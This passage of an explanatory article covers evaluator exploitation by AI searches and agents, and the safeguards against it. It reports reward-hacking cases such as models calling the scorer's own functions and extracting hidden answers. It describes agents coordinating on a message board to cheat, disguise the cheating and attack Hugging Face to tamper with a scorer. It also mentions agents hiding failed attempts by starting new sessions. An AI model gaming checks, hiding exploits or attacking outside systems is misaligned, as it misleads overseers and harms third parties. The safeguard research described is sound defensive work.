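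Before each search, an assistant agent looked for known loopholes in the evaluation, and users could test the setup in a sandbox. This caught many common faults, but the search still found others. The mathematicians learned to launch a short exploratory run, inspect the results and restart with a tighter evaluation. Since the programs often ran to more than a thousand lines, users mostly judged them by looking at pictures of the mathematical objects they produced and at how the score progressed. Some users knew roughly what the answer should be, so they could more easily recognise an implausible score.

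Mathematicians can often check a finished result exactly, which most users of previews cannot do. If a program produces an arrangement of spheres around a central one, anyone with the coordinates can calculate the distances and confirm that none overlap. The online shop has no equivalent check for its database script, because the staging copy lacks the records that matter. Bäuerle and colleagues, whose employer develops AlphaEvolve, call exploits frequent but do not report how many of the experiments contained one.

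In another case, programs made unintended use of the evaluator itself. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) compared ways of organising searches with language models, and one of its tasks, CloudCast, was to write an algorithm for sending data between cloud providers as cheaply as possible. Some programs written by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash looked for the evaluator's functions while they were being scored, tried to use them to test several options, and kept the best. Such a program runs its own preview loop inside the preview, which it could not do in real use because it would not have the evaluator. Its score is therefore weak evidence of the savings it would deliver.

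The score was 1/(1 + cost), with the cost in dollars. Genuine programs reached about 0.01 (a cost of $99), while exploits typically exceeded 0.015 (less than $66). Sakarvadia and colleagues discovered the problem by reading programs and then discarded every result above 0.015. This filter would also discard a program that genuinely cut the cost by more than a third, and it would keep an exploit that scored 0.012. Most of the methods gave the model earlier high-scoring programs to improve on, and the filter was applied only after the searches, so exploits may already have influenced later programs.

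### Stronger searches and real hardware

An evaluator that has worked well for years can fail on a more capable agent. *AI Finds A Way* describes an agent trained to play the dungeon game NetHack. Its task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. An automatic check recorded success in 40% of attempts, where earlier methods had often failed, but the agent never went down to look for the Oracle. It stayed on the first level, where it hunted for a yellow mould and ate it. This made its character hallucinate, so monsters changed their appearance at random. When a monster beside the agent happened to look like the Oracle, the check recorded a success.

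The check relied on what the screen showed, so it could not distinguish the Oracle from a hallucination. Earlier agents had not found this fault. The researchers suspect theirs did because its reward, derived from a language model's judgement of progress, led it to explore more thoroughly. A preview's good record with weaker agents is therefore limited evidence that it will withstand a stronger one.

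Testing on real hardware does not remove the problem either. In another case from *AI Finds A Way*, researchers used artificial evolution to configure a real electronic circuit as an oscillator, which should produce a steady signal. They withheld capacitors, the parts that normally set the rhythm. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit had become a radio receiver that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. The scoring program sampled the output for only two thousandths of a second, during which the signal looked stable. Building one of the solar designs would eliminate the ray tracer's errors, but the result would still depend on what the builders measured and for how long.

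### Agents that tried to fool their scorer

The solar search could only submit designs and receive scores. An agent with general computer tools can also study how its evaluator works and try to influence it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents did this on a large scale during ExploitGym, a test of their ability to exploit software weaknesses. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident.

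*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat. Within hours, they had a general way to obtain answers without solving the tasks. They then spent days working together on ways to make the scorer accept those answers. This effort led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and about 700 agents joined it. The most common reason for joining in the agents' recorded reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it.

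Tampering with the preview differs from finding a plan that an untouched preview wrongly accepts. The floating panels passed because the simulator ignored gravity, and a check for supports was enough to exclude them. Preventing tampering requires limiting what agents can access and recording their actions in a log they cannot alter.

These agents attacked a real company while still taking a test, so tampering can also cause harm before any plan has passed. The statistical limits for adaptive querying did not apply, because the agents also learned from one another.

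The agent that set up the message board had concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately. In *ImpossibleBench*, letting models flag such tasks for a person greatly reduced exploits by some of them, but nobody knows whether it would have helped here. The agents also wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers clearly obtained by cheating, and this belief drove much of their effort to disguise the cheating. An agent that expects a check may therefore try to hide an exploit instead of abandoning it.

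Greenblatt adds that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. The investigation covered one week and about 1,300 records supplied by OpenAI, and by agreement it did not assess how effective the company's safeguards were. Most of the activity came from an unreleased internal OpenAI model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had evaluated the month before, accounted for roughly 5%.

### One model with three scores

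In that earlier evaluation, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the evaluation or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model tested in the same setup, and the estimate depended heavily on how it treated those attempts:

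| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

None of the three treatments measures what the model could have done without cheating. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task, although it may not have tried. Counting it as a success gives an extracted answer the same credit as completed work. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several especially informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. If the model cheated mainly on tasks it found hard, discarding those attempts also removed the best evidence of its limits.

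METR considers none of the figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR also says the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. An evaluator who recorded only passes and failures, without checking for cheating, would have reached the highest of the three estimates.

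The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), built a tool to search the transcripts of its past evaluations. CAISI found several cases in which models had successfully cheated on coding and cybersecurity tests, for instance by looking up published solutions online. Some of the original scores may therefore have counted unrecognised cheating as passes.

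An account NIST published in late 2025 defines cheating by the evaluator's intent. A solution can count as cheating even if the model broke no stated rule and nothing indicated that the solution was unwelcome. By this standard, the floating panels count as cheating, whether or not the search had any intent. NIST chose this definition because an unintended solution makes a score a poor guide to performance elsewhere, even if the model had no warning. It can also make comparisons unfair, since a model that solves a task as intended may score lower than one that exploits a loophole.

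NIST cites a case in which Scale AI, a company that also evaluates models, caught models searching the internet for the answers to benchmark questions. When the company blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

### Missing rates and missing cases

The solar search shows that a simulator from published research can contain faults that only an aggressive search exposes. Estimating how often such faults lead to false passes would require examining a known number of searches in the same way, which most case reports do not do. Sakarvadia and colleagues report the scores that exploits typically reached but not how many exploits there were.

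The figures from the Hugging Face incident can mislead for a different reason. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, but they were exchanging messages and building on one another's work, so they amount to one large event and the proportion does not predict what an isolated agent would do. Systematic tests are better suited to comparing models. In one, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models that the UK's AI Security Institute examined tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In controlled experiments, coding agents cheated in anywhere from almost none to most of their attempts, depending on the model and the setup.

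Published cases are also a biased sample. *AI Finds A Way* contains 26 anecdotes chosen for their surprising results, 16 of them newly documented by the researchers involved. Searches that produced ordinary, correct answers had little chance of inclusion, as did exploits that nobody noticed.

The exploits that reviewers catch can differ greatly from exploits as a whole, as an invented example shows. Suppose a laboratory's searches produce 100 exploits, 20 with absurdly high scores and 80 with modest, believable gains. Reviewers catch 18 of the absurd ones but only four of the modest ones. In the resulting reports, 82% of known exploits look absurd, although only 20% of all exploits do. The laboratory accepts the other 78 exploits as genuine results, and 76 of them look reasonable.

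The same bias makes a decline in reported cases hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was so easy to see, because more dangerous tendencies would probably have been visible too. If future models showed far less misbehaviour, METR would worry that they might have learned to avoid detection.

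## Safeguards that have been tested

A check for floating solar panels helped only after someone had noticed the problem. Researchers have also tested safeguards against false passes that nobody has noticed yet. These safeguards change how the preview scores plans, change the conditions for accepting a plan, or limit what an accepted plan can do.

### Marking down unfamiliar answers

A learned scorer is usually most accurate on plans that resemble its training data. A long search finds unusual plans, and some of them score highly only because of the scorer's errors. *Pessimism* means scoring each plan by a cautious lower estimate, which marks down plans whose scores are uncertain.

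Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, applied this idea to a reward model that picks the best of *N* answers from a language model. Their method, *caution*, adds a second neural network called the predictor. They trained it on typical answers from the language model to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of each answer. The predictor does this well for the kinds of answers it saw in training and badly for others, so its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The adjusted score is

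cautious score = *r* − *λ* · *α*

where *r* is the reward model's score, *α* is the predictor's squared error and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an exploit scores 3 with an error of 2, and an honest answer scores 2 with an error of 0.2. With *λ* = 0.8, the exploit drops to 1.4 and the honest answer to 1.84, so the honest answer wins.

The researchers trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then tested caution with up to 512 answers per problem (*N*) on new GSM8K problems, harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and difficult reasoning tasks from other fields (BigBench-Hard). Each cell gives the best accuracy at any *N*, followed by the accuracy at *N* = 512.

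| Score used to pick the answer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Caution alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

Yu and colleagues' table shows that accuracy with caution on GSM8K fell 1.5 points from its peak as *N* grew, although their text says it kept rising. Caution still removed most of the decline that occurred without it on GSM8K, and about half on BigBench-Hard. On the two harder collections, caution worked better without the reward model, whose scores apparently did more harm than good.

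Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's representations more accurately, but final accuracy on GSM8K was lower with them (78% to 80%) than with smaller ones (81% to 82%). A predictor that handles unfamiliar answers well can no longer be used to detect them.

In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and caution moved it down to 996th. The answer also wasn't in the required format, which the researchers think is probably why it looked unfamiliar. Some of the benefit may therefore come from selecting properly formatted answers rather than detecting reasoning mistakes.

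This method fails when an exploit looks familiar. If the exploit in the worked example had an error of 0.2 instead of 2, its cautious score would be 2.84 and the agent would choose it. Tian and colleagues ran into this problem with world models, where novelty tests were almost useless and the round-trip check did better. No novelty test would flag the shop's ten-digit script either, because it is ordinary code. The method can also reject a correct plan for being unusual. It needs a learned scorer, so it cannot be added directly to a physics simulator or a test suite.

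### Demanding stronger evidence before accepting a change

Another way to deal with lucky scores is to make acceptance harder. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested this on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, the model writes four new versions, and a program scores them on the same small set of test cases. The usual *greedy* rule accepts the best new version if it scores higher than the current one. Hu and Tang used a separate set of 600 cases as the held-out check.

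The first rewrite often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of new versions were better than the one they would replace. Under the greedy rule, the final version's score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test cases and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

Hu and Tang compared the greedy rule with three stricter ones. A significance test accepted a new version only if its advantage was unlikely to be chance. On a task of sorting questions by type, this test gave up 7.4 points of real improvement for a smaller model and 12.3 for a larger one. "Select-then-confirm" picked the best version on half the cases and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 cases, its final versions were on average 1.6 points worse than the greedy rule's. A Bayesian rule, which discounted each measured gain using results from pilot runs, was on average 2.1 points worse.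 These last two differences could be due to chance, but none of the stricter rules beat the greedy one over whole runs.

One possible reason is that the greedy rule becomes stricter by itself. Suppose the current version is right 60% of the time but scored 72% on the test cases by luck. A new version that is right 65% of the time will usually score below 72%, so the rule rejects it. This blocks many harmful changes but can also keep a lucky version in place for a long time. Hu and Tang call this *lock-in* and say their data are consistent with it but do not prove it.

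A small audit was more useful. The researchers scored the starting version and the current version on 64 cases not used in selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the search used. The audit removed the average bias in the reported improvement and cut its typical error (root mean square) from 15.5 points to 5.7.

An estimate with an error of that size still can't confirm a small gain, but it can expose a large false one. When the model started from instructions that were already good, the gains reported by loops with 16 test cases were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while the real changes were −2.2 and 0.0. All these tests used Qwen models with at most 27 billion parameters, and the plans were sets of instructions, not actions with consequences.

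### A guarantee for every accepted change

Sun and colleagues designed REUSE to limit the chance that any accepted change in an entire run is false. The agent learns only which version, if any, was accepted. The rule then gives each comparison an error allowance, small enough that the allowances for every possible history of decisions add up to no more than a chosen total *α*:

allowance = *α* / [*t*(*t* + 1) · (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) · C(*t* − 1, *p*) · *K*ᵖ⁺¹]

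Here *t* is the round, *p* is the number of versions accepted so far, *K* is the number of candidates per round, and C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to distribute *p* acceptances over the earlier rounds. With *α* = 5% and *K* = 8, the allowance is about 0.16% in the first round and about two in a billion in the tenth round after two acceptances.

The test uses only cases where one version succeeds and the other fails, and calculates how likely the result would be if a coin toss decided each one. A new version that never loses such a case needs about 10 wins to be accepted in the first round and about 30 in the tenth. With only 16 test cases, as in some of Hu and Tang's runs, REUSE could not accept any new version by the tenth round.

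A language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that predicts forest cover from map data. The experiment tested each rule in 30 runs with a reused set of 2,000 cases and 30 runs with a reused set of 10,000 cases. Each run lasted 200 rounds. Improvements are measured in percentage points on a held-out set.

| Acceptance rule | False acceptances, 2,000 cases | Real improvement | False acceptances, 10,000 cases | Real improvement |
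|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the best candidate if it scores higher | 75 of about 390 | 7.04 | 71 of about 426 | 7.19 |
| Significance test at 5% for each candidate | 4 of about 192 | 6.45 | 3 of about 243 | 7.23 |
| Total error of 5% split equally over all comparisons | 0 of about 39 | 2.35 | 0 of about 195 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 of about 96 | 7.02 | 0 of about 177 | 7.19 |

The simplest rule made dozens of false acceptances but still ended with practically the same program quality as REUSE, because later improvements made up for the harmful changes. REUSE is therefore most valuable when each accepted version goes into real use and a bad one does lasting damage. Its guarantee may add little if only the final version matters.

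The agent in this experiment could also try ideas on 20,000 other examples with full feedback. An agent that got feedback only from the protected test set would probably find accept-or-reject verdicts much harder to work with. The guarantee covers chance and adaptation to the test cases, but not anything missing from the whole set.

### Why the final check needs fresh data

REUSE can use the same test set repeatedly because its allowances account for what the agent learns from each verdict. Without such a correction, a held-out check becomes another preview once the agent uses the verdict to revise its plan. If the check accepts 2% of wrong plans and the agent submits 20 different wrong plans, the chance that at least one gets through is 33%, assuming the chances are independent. The risk is higher still if the agent receives detailed reports.

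Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes freezing each candidate before drawing a new sample to test it. If the agent uses the result to revise the candidate, the revised version needs another new sample. Fresh samples stop the agent from fitting its plan to known cases, but if it tries many wrong plans, one could still pass by luck, so the method allows less error on each successive test. With a total allowance of 5% and two measures to test, the allowance per measure for sampling error is 0.76% on the first candidate and 0.0076% on the tenth. The numbering must not restart after a rejection or a change of strategy.

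The method also corrects for an evaluator that is too generous. It compares the usual evaluator with a more trusted procedure, such as review by several people, on a separate sample. It then subtracts a cautious estimate of how much the usual evaluator overscores from the measured gain.

Lonkar tested this only in a statistical simulation, with 3,000 series of ten candidates per condition. When the evaluator overstated gains by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a rule without the correction accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 series. With the correction, this never happened. The contrast follows almost directly from the design, because harmful candidates had a true effect of −0.10, which the evaluator turned into +0.15, well above the pass mark of 0.05, and only about three series in 3,000 would contain no harmful candidate.

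The simulation is more informative about how much data the corrected rule needs. With 5,000 test cases and 5,000 correction cases per measure for each candidate, the rule accepted only 66% of the good candidates. It needed 20,000 of each to accept them all. Few organisations could draw that many fresh cases every time an agent revises a plan.

### A second agent that inspects passing programs

Another safeguard is to check the plan with something other than the preview. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026), a system called Vesper searches for programs that pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of the circles' radii is as large as possible. After a program passes the scorer, a separate agent reads its code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Vesper keeps exploits out of the pool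 of programs that later attempts build on.

The inspector flagged about 8% of the programs written by the larger model, gpt-5.2-codex, in one setup and 17% in another. It flagged none from the smaller gpt-5.1-codex-mini. In runs of the larger model without an inspector, the highest recorded score was more than ten billion, although the best valid packings score about 2.636.

Ishibashi and colleagues' results do not clearly support their conclusion that inspection improved the larger model's search. After they discarded every score above 3 from the uninspected runs, the best remaining score was 2.63599, exactly the same as the best inspected run. In this task, a simple limit on plausible scores was as effective as the inspector for finding the best packing, but such a limit would not catch an exploit that adds only a small amount to the score.

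The researchers also conclude that more capable models produce more exploits, but they compared only two models, with two runs per condition. The inspector was always the smaller model, so the 0% comes from a model reviewing programs by another copy of itself. The smaller model's runs without an inspector contained no impossible scores either, which makes blatant exploits unlikely but does not rule out subtle ones. The researchers did not measure how often the inspector was right. In *ImpossibleBench*, language-model judges caught most exploits in short programs but many fewer in large ones, so good results on circle packing may not extend to large software projects.

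### Reading the result by a separate path

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) describes a more independent check for a commercial agent that edits spreadsheets. The agent writes formulas without seeing their results. A separate spreadsheet program then recalculates the whole workbook, and other software reads back the values. A small language model compares them with the task. If it finds a discrepancy, the agent makes a correction and the check runs again, up to two times.

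The check ran on 397 tasks, and 40 of the workbooks contained errors. It flagged eight of those 40 and none of the 357 correct workbooks. The agent repaired six of the eight. The check missed the other 32 errors, so about 8% of the workbooks it approved were still wrong, compared with 10% of all workbooks before the check.

A simple condition determines whether such a check helps:

(1 − *p*) · *c* · *r* > *p* · *f* · *b*

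Here *p* is the share of work that is already right, *c* is the share of errors the check catches, and *r* is the share of caught errors the agent repairs. The rate of false alarms is *f*, and *b* is how often a false alarm leads the agent to spoil correct work. In this case the left side is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.75, or 1.5 percentage points, and the right side is zero.

When the model that had written the formulas also did the comparison, the number of repaired tasks fell from six to two. Dastidar attributes the difference to the small checker's independence and specialised training, but these were single runs, and the experiment didn't include an independent checker without special training. The small checker was also not fully independent, because its developers had trained it on examples from Claude Opus 4.6, the model that edited the spreadsheets. The company that sells the agent ran the evaluation.

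### When two checks have the same blind spot

Suppose a preview and a second check each accept 10% of wrong plans. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of wrong plans pass both. But if 80% of the wrong plans that pass the preview do so because of something both checks leave out, at least 8% of all wrong plans pass both. The second check then catches at most a fifth of the wrong plans that the preview accepted.

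Blind spots shared by the two checks matter more when the agent can revise its plan. The loop discards any plan that either check rejects, so the only wrong plans that survive are those that neither check can detect. If the agent sees both verdicts, it can revise towards such plans.

Using a different model may not be enough to avoid this. Two models from different companies would both approve the shop's ten-digit script if they saw only staging data. The spreadsheet check is arguably more independent because the recalculation gives it information that the agent did not have. But recalculating will not reveal a mistake if the agent and the checker misread the task in the same way. Developers could measure how often two checks miss the same errors by planting several kinds of known errors and counting how many pass both.

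### Approving a controller before it runs

A preview may leave out part of reality, however strict the acceptance rule. Data from real operation do not have this problem, but collecting them by running an untested plan is dangerous. Dejavu, a method presented in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026), avoids this danger by taking real-world data only from a controller that is already running safely, the *baseline*. The candidate to replace it trains in a simulator.

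Dejavu reweights the baseline's recorded runs to estimate how much harm the candidate would have done. Suppose the baseline brakes 20% of the time in a certain situation, and the candidate would brake 40% of the time. A recorded run in which the baseline braked there then counts double. Over several steps, the ratios multiply:

weight = product over all steps of (candidate's chance of the action) / (baseline's chance of the action)

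Dejavu uses the weighted runs to calculate an upper confidence limit on the average harm the candidate causes, such as through collisions. The limit stays valid however often the operator checks it as new data arrive. If the limit falls to the permitted level or below, the candidate replaces the baseline.

The guarantee covers an unlimited series of updates. In its simplest form, test number *k*, counting from zero, gets 1/[(*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)] of the total allowed error. If the total is 5%, the first three tests get 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and the shares of all the tests add up to 5%. Dejavu refines this by carrying unused error allowance forward when a candidate passes.

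The guarantee holds no matter how inaccurate the simulator is. A poor simulator produces candidates that fail the test or need more real data to pass it. Tangri and Calliess report that experiments on three benchmarks with deliberately inaccurate simulators support the theory.

The guarantee depends on four stated assumptions: the cost of each step has a known maximum, the initial controller is safe, the weights stay below a known cap, and nobody trains or chooses the candidate using real data or test results from the current baseline.

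The candidate has to behave much like the baseline for its weights to stay under the cap. If every action in a 100-step run is 10% more likely under the candidate, the weight is about 13,800. Dejavu cuts off weights above the cap, which makes the candidate look safer than it is. A baseline that never brakes also provides no evidence about braking.

The ban on using test results also rules out an ordinary preview loop, because the guarantee no longer applies if an agent reads a refusal and revises the candidate to pass on the same records. Real conditions must also stay the same as when the baseline data was collected. Even when these requirements are met, "safe" refers to the average cost, so individual accidents can still happen.

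The shop's migration script runs only once and has no earlier version whose records could be reweighted, so a limited first release, or *canary*, is more practical. The agent could convert a random 1% of the customer records (5,000) and leave the old column in place. About 200 of these customers would come from the acquired firm, which should be enough for someone comparing the two columns to notice the missing digits. If the agent converted the shop's oldest accounts first, the release might include no customers from the acquired firm. Lonkar recommends a canary even after a candidate passes its audit, but warns that restoring the old configuration does not undo actions already taken outside the system.

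### Holding back irreversible effects

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) delays such actions until it has checked them. While the agent works, the system applies its file changes to a temporary copy and holds outgoing messages and requests in an *outbox*. It also records which results the agent used to produce each change, message or request. When the task is finished, Cordon checks everything together, then either commits the changes and sends what is in the outbox or discards it all.

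Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single step does. Suppose an agent investigating a service failure reads a log that contains a secret access key, summarises the log and prepares a message to a team channel. Each step is permitted, but the message could expose the key because it derives from that log. Cordon records this connection, so it can stop the message before it is sent.

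Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky multi-step workflows. Without protection, the agents caused a forbidden effect in all 45. Adaptations of existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. On two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, agents completed about as much work as before. The researchers built the adaptations themselves, so the comparison may not reflect how well commercial products work. The 45 workflows were also not a random sample of what goes wrong in practice.

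Cordon's check can stop only what its rules cover. The ten-digit script uses permitted data to make a change that the shop requested, so a check on authority and data flow would approve it. The boundary gives a better check or a person a chance to step in, but it doesn't show which phone numbers are correct. The agent also gets no real replies to messages that are held back, so a task that depends on a reply has to be split into parts. And if the agent can read why the commit check rejected its work and try again, it can use that check as another preview, revising until it passes.

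### When to ask a person

The retry statistics suggest a rule for *deference*, which means stopping and handing the decision to a person. The system that runs the preview records every failed attempt at a task. When a plan passes, the system estimates the chance *q* that the pass is false, based on how many attempts came before it. The agent asks a person if

*q* · *C* > *A*

where *C* is the cost of a false pass and *A* is the cost of asking. Earlier calculations gave the chance of a false pass in an invented mix of easy and hard tasks as 16% on the first attempt and 46% on the eleventh. Suppose that asking a person costs $50.

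| Cost of a false pass | Expected loss, first-attempt pass | Decision | Expected loss, eleventh-attempt pass | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $32 | Act | $92 | Ask |
| $20,000 | $3,200 | Ask | $9,200 | Ask |

When a plan passes on the first attempt, asking is worthwhile if a false pass would be more than about six times as bad as asking. When it passes on the eleventh, the threshold drops to just over twice as bad. The number of attempts changes the decision only between these two thresholds. A false pass on an irreversible action that could do serious damage is usually far above both, so the agent should ask even if the plan passed on the first attempt.

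The rule assumes that the reviewer always catches a false pass. If the reviewer catches only a share *d*, the left side becomes *d* · *q* · *C*. If a false pass costs $200 and the reviewer catches half of them, the benefit of asking about the eleventh-attempt pass falls from $92 to $46, less than the $50 cost of asking. Reviewers should therefore see the failed attempts and what the agent changed after each one, which could help them find the error.

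A second check can reduce the need to ask. If it never rejects a right plan and catches 90% of the wrong plans that pass the preview, the chance that a plan passing on the eleventh attempt is wrong drops from 46% to about 8%. If it catches only 20% of them, as the spreadsheet check did, the chance drops to about 41%.

This rule is inferred from the statistics and has not been tested. Stroebl and colleagues calculated when a model should stop retrying, and *ImpossibleBench* let agents flag a task for a person. REUSE and Lonkar's method require stronger evidence as attempts accumulate. None of these experiments used the number of failed previews to decide when to consult a person.

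The most serious objection is that *q* is unknown for a real agent until someone measures it. The 16% and 46% figures assume invented rates and an agent that does not learn from feedback. An agent that reads its error reports may submit better plans over time, so a late pass could deserve more trust than an early one. To find out, developers would have to check samples of early and late passes by an independent method. If they checked 100 of each and found 16 false passes among the early ones and 46 among the late ones, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 10% to 24% and 37% to 56%, which is precise enough for many decisions. They would need to repeat the check whenever the agent, the preview or the kind of task changed.

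Another objection is that an agent could hide its failures by opening a new session, passing the task to another agent, or testing parts of the plan with its own scripts before using the official preview. It might do this without intending to deceive anyone, since starting afresh is a normal way to deal with a plan that isn't working. The preview system should therefore keep the count itself, in a log the agent cannot change, and attach it to the task instead of the session. Lonkar's ban on resetting the audit number has the same purpose. The log will still miss previews that the agent runs privately, and training an agent to avoid referrals could encourage it to run more private previews.

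A low count is also no evidence against tampering, because an agent that finds the expected answers or changes the scorer can pass on its first recorded attempt. The rule would then treat its plan as one of the safest.
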